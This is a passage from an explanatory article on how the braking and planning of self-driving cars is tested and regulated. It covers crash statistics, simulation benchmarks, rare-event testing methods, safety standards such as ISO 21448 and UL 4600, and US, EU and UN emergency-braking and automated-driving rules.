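| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The total number of crashes is a poor measure of missed braking because it includes crashes in which another driver hit a self-driving car that had stopped. A company could lower its total by reducing needless stops, even if its cars still failed to brake as often as before when braking was necessary.

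The same formula applies to a single behaviour, such as stopping for cyclists. To show with 95% confidence that a car misses no more than one in 10,000 of these stops, testers need to see it make about 30,000 of them without a miss.

### What an update does to the record

The calculation counts every mile as a trial of the same driving system, but a company that retrains its network every few months is testing a new version each time.

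Suppose earlier versions drove 200 million miles and the current version has driven 20 million, all without a death. Counting all 220 million miles, the company can claim a rate of at most 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Counting only the current version's miles, it can claim only that the rate is at most 15, about 14 times the human rate. How much the older miles should count depends on how similarly the versions behave.

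Retraining can change decisions it was not meant to change, so engineers have to check how similar the new version is to the old one. Running both on a million recorded scenes shows where their decisions differ, but not what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

### Recorded driving and simulated driving

Open-loop scores, which measure how closely a planner matches recorded driving, can be a poor guide to how it drives in a closed-loop test.

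*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) compares learned and rule-based planners on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Learned planners were good at forecasting the human driver's path but had trouble driving safely, while rule-based planners showed the opposite pattern. The best score for forecasting, called the open-loop score, went to PDM-Open, a network that could not brake for other road users because its only inputs were the centre line of the lane and the car's own motion.

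*Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving* (2024) gives these scores, out of 100:

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, others replay recordings | Closed-loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (mostly rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Closed simulates several speeds and lane positions a few seconds ahead and picks the best. Its closed-loop scores are high partly because it judges its options by measures close to the ones the benchmark uses. PDM-Open's result is harder to dismiss. The planner came first on a test of how closely it matched human driving, even though it can't respond to a pedestrian.

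The distance measure barely penalizes missed braking. One second into a gentle stop at 2 m/s², a trajectory that holds its speed is only 1 m too long, and few recorded seconds involve a stop. The measure can also penalize a safe planner for choosing differently from the human. If the human steered around a parked van and the planner stops behind it, the planner's error is large even though stopping was safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists this penalty on valid alternatives among the reasons the two kinds of score disagree.

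As a compromise, *NAVSIM* (2024) simulates the planner's trajectory for a few seconds while other road users follow their recorded paths. If the car causes a collision, the score is zero, however closely its trajectory matched the human's. In tests on many planners, this score tracked closed-loop results much better than distance from the human's trajectory did. It still sometimes ranks planners differently from closed-loop tests, and the *Planning-Oriented* survey recommends treating it as a proxy and adding at least one test in reactive traffic.

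Closed-loop tests also have limits. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, includes real recordings and scenes in the CARLA simulator, but only the simulated scenes can react to the planner. They show a trade-off between progress and safety that the recordings do not, because a recording fixes how far the car travels. However, the two planners' results were too close to tell which was better. Good results in CARLA are also weak evidence that a planner will handle real cones and signs, which Waymo's cars drove past in 2026.

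### Making rare events common

Dangerous events are as rare in ordinary simulated traffic as in real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins happen once every 100,000 miles and a planner brakes too late for 1% of them, it crashes once every 10 million miles. Engineers would then have to simulate about 100 million miles to see ten crashes.

They can instead make the cut-in happen in every second simulated mile and correct for it afterwards:

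crash rate = (1/n) Σ crashᵢ × p(i) / q(i)

Here crashᵢ is 1 if simulated mile i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, p(i) is the probability of that mile's traffic on real roads, and q(i) is its probability in the test. With cut-ins in half the miles, ten crashes take about 2,000 miles, which makes the test 50,000 times shorter. Each crash counts for 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate is still the correct rate of one crash per 10 million miles.

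With many vehicles on the road, it is hard to know which manoeuvre to make more common and when. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) uses reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic to make these choices. Very few moments in traffic affect whether a crash follows, so ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost no useful signal. The paper's method removes the uncritical moments from the training data and joins up the critical ones, so if 20 of 6,000 moments in a drive matter, the network learns from those 20.

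Testing with this method was reportedly 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. The method was also tried on a real car on test tracks, with simulated dangerous vehicles around it.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds on the same idea and adjusts the traffic to the vehicle being tested. This is useful because planners have different weaknesses. Traffic designed to expose late braking for cut-ins may not reveal the weakness of a planner that handles cut-ins well but ignores cyclists.

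*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) addresses the shortage of crashes in another way, using a risk field that assigns a level of danger to the space around road users. A learning program then gets feedback from near misses as well as collisions, which makes learning easier. However, someone has to define the field, and if it treats a towed pickup as an ordinary car, it will understate the danger of the part that sticks out.

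All of these results depend on the simulator. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the traffic model assumes, the real crash rate from cut-ins is three times the estimate. If the simulator gives the planner a ready-made list of vehicles, the test does not show whether the cameras would have detected them. The method can also make an event more common only if the traffic model can produce it.

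### Situations nobody listed

Engineers can estimate how often something new will turn up, even though they can't say what it will be. A method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's uses the situations seen exactly once:

P(next situation is a new type) ≈ types seen once / situations seen

Suppose test cars have recorded two million situations, and 40 types of situation appeared only once. The chance that the next situation is a new type is about one in 50,000. A fleet that encounters 100,000 situations a day would encounter about two new types a day.

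The estimate doesn't show whether those two are dangerous, and it depends on how people sort the recordings. If they file every bus under "bus", they won't count an articulated bus with its front section hidden as new. No test method avoids this problem, because someone has to choose the scenarios, write the traffic model or define the danger. Driving on real roads exposes the vehicle to unlisted situations, but only as often as they naturally occur, and sometimes with people in the vehicle's path.

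### Three voluntary standards

Standards bodies have published guidance on how to argue that a vehicle is safe despite these gaps. Three documents matter most for a learned braking decision, and compliance with them is voluntary.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers failed parts and faults in the electronics and software. If a network works as trained but drives into a cyclist, the failure falls under ISO 21448. Developers have to look for weaknesses in the design and for conditions that expose them, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle. They reduce known hazards by changing the system or restricting where it drives. For unknown hazards, they have to argue from testing and field data that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

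ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers start from what the car must do safely and use that to set requirements for the network and its data. If the car has to stop for cyclists at night, the training and test recordings need to include enough cyclists at night, approaching from different directions. Developers continue the checks after release because the roads may change.

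UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It grew out of a draft led by Koopman. It lists topics and common mistakes that developers must address or justify leaving out, and it calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for braking.

### A safety case for a cyclist

Motional's experimental planner, which ignored a cyclist while other software stopped the car, shows how the UL 4600 approach could work. The claim at the top is that the car stops for a cyclist in its path. Below it are smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

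| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Motional's experimental car |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the cyclist in time | Detection tests at different distances, angles and light levels | The perception software had detected the cyclist |
| The planner chooses to stop | Trajectories recorded before any safety rule acts on them | False: the chosen trajectories led to a collision |
| The safety rules stop the car if the planner doesn't | Tests with a planner that never brakes | True in the track tests |
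| The planner and the rules seldom fail together | Failure rates for each, and for both at once | The planner always failed, so the rules were the only protection |
| The company notices if any of this changes | An alert when rules reject trajectories near cyclists | An alert of this kind would have revealed the fault |

The car's stops on the track support the third claim but not the second. When the claims are written separately, someone has to ask for the planner's own trajectories.

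A weakness of the method is that the company writes its own safety case. A team that has never thought of cyclists as a separate input may not write the second claim, and an assessor can only judge the evidence they receive. UL 4600's lists of topics reduce this risk but can't remove it.

### Emergency-braking rules

Carmakers don't yet have to meet FMVSS 127, the US standard on automatic emergency braking. The regulator has proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031, but the existing dates stand until it issues a final rule (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*). A court challenge by a carmakers' association was on hold in spring 2026, according to the National Law Review.

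The standard requires systems to brake automatically for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. NHTSA estimated that this would save at least 360 lives a year. Land Line reports that the agency now fears carmakers could be unable to certify some cars by 2029 and so be barred from selling them. Safety advocates call the deadline extension unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek. The rule's tests cover vehicles and pedestrians but not cyclists.

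UN Regulation 152, the equivalent emergency braking standard in many other countries, has been in force since 2020, and later amendments extended it to cyclists. The EU has required all new cars to brake automatically in an emergency for other vehicles since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. The United States does not apply UN regulations of this type.

Both rules test whether the car brakes in set situations, regardless of whether a network or written code makes the decision. This is fair to all designs, but the tests cover only the last moments before a collision. A car whose learned planner runs red lights or responds late to every ordinary hazard could still pass.

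A proposed change to the US brake standard, FMVSS 135, would measure stopping distance for cars without pedals from the moment the driving system sends the electronic braking command, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A car's brakes could therefore meet the standard even if its planner never sent that command on the road.

### The UN rules on automated driving

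On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules don't cover driver assistance systems such as openpilot and the supervised version of Tesla's system. A separate UN regulation, No. 171, covers driver control assistance.

The rules exist in two legal forms. UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, will let a vehicle approved in one participating country be sold in the others. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026 that they had six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. An official told AFP that it was expected to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The other form is Global Technical Regulation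 26, whose participants include the United States, Canada and China. It applies to carmakers only once a country writes it into its own law.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The draft also requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, a data recorder and a process for reporting dangerous events after release. It sets no numerical limits on performance, but it includes a duty to "aim to mitigate" the severity of a collision that the car can't avoid. Uber's rule against braking hard in that situation would have violated this duty.

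None of this singles out learned planners, and regulators have started to ask whether it should. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed a review of end-to-end systems in October 2026, citing the difficulty of seeing how they reach decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. The review could lead to requirements specific to these systems.

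The Netherlands proposed a different approach the same month. Manufacturers would run a management system covering training data, model development and changes, and authorities would not have to re-approve each model update. Catching a fault like the one in Waymo's August 2025 release would then depend on the manufacturer's own change control.

### National rules

A binding 2022 EU regulation already requires the driving systems of fully automated vehicles to be approved before sale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026.

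The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against existing standards. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country won't copy the UN text into its law. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. It is now updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on what a system must be able to do in traffic. The comment period runs until July 2027.

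China helped draft the UN rules and is preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The national standards are not yet in force.

The UK passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but the government planned to have the full approval scheme running only in the second half of 2027. The act's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted driving, and it applies whether or not the braking is controlled by a neural network.

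### Crash totals or specific behaviours

People who want to judge self-driving cars by outcomes argue that deaths and injuries are what matter. Crash statistics also include situations nobody thought to test. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives a reason not to wait for perfection, since cars allowed on the road earlier might improve faster and save more lives overall. It also warns that a crash by an immature system could cause a public backlash large enough to stop the industry.

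Koopman wants evidence that a car behaves properly in particular situations, such as around school buses, as well as good average performance. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, argued in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that the failures of self-driving systems are hard to predict. If so, a good past record gives only limited reassurance about future failures.

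A hypothetical fleet has about 0.55 deaths per 100 million miles, half the human rate of 1.09. An update then makes its cars pass one in ten stopped school buses, which adds one child's death per billion miles. This raises the fleet's rate to 0.65, still far below the human rate. Someone who looks only at the overall death rate would keep the cars running, but someone who looks at behaviour would say that saving lives elsewhere doesn't excuse a company for leaving a known, repairable fault in place.

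Detecting the fault from the total would also take far too long. It takes roughly 36 billion miles to detect a rise from 0.55 to 0.65 with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success. A test with 30 stopped buses would have a 96% chance of catching the car passing at least one of them. For missed braking, behavioural tests are much better evidence than crash statistics before a release, provided the tests include a stopped bus. Crash statistics are more useful after it, as a check on whatever the tests left out.

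The European Commission has presented measures that could give earlier warning than crashes, including the time to collision and the distance to the vehicle ahead. In data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance measure ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a random moment of normal driving 88.3% of the time. But the data came from human drivers. A planner that keeps a generous distance in traffic but has no input for cyclists would look safe on this measure until it encountered a cyclist.
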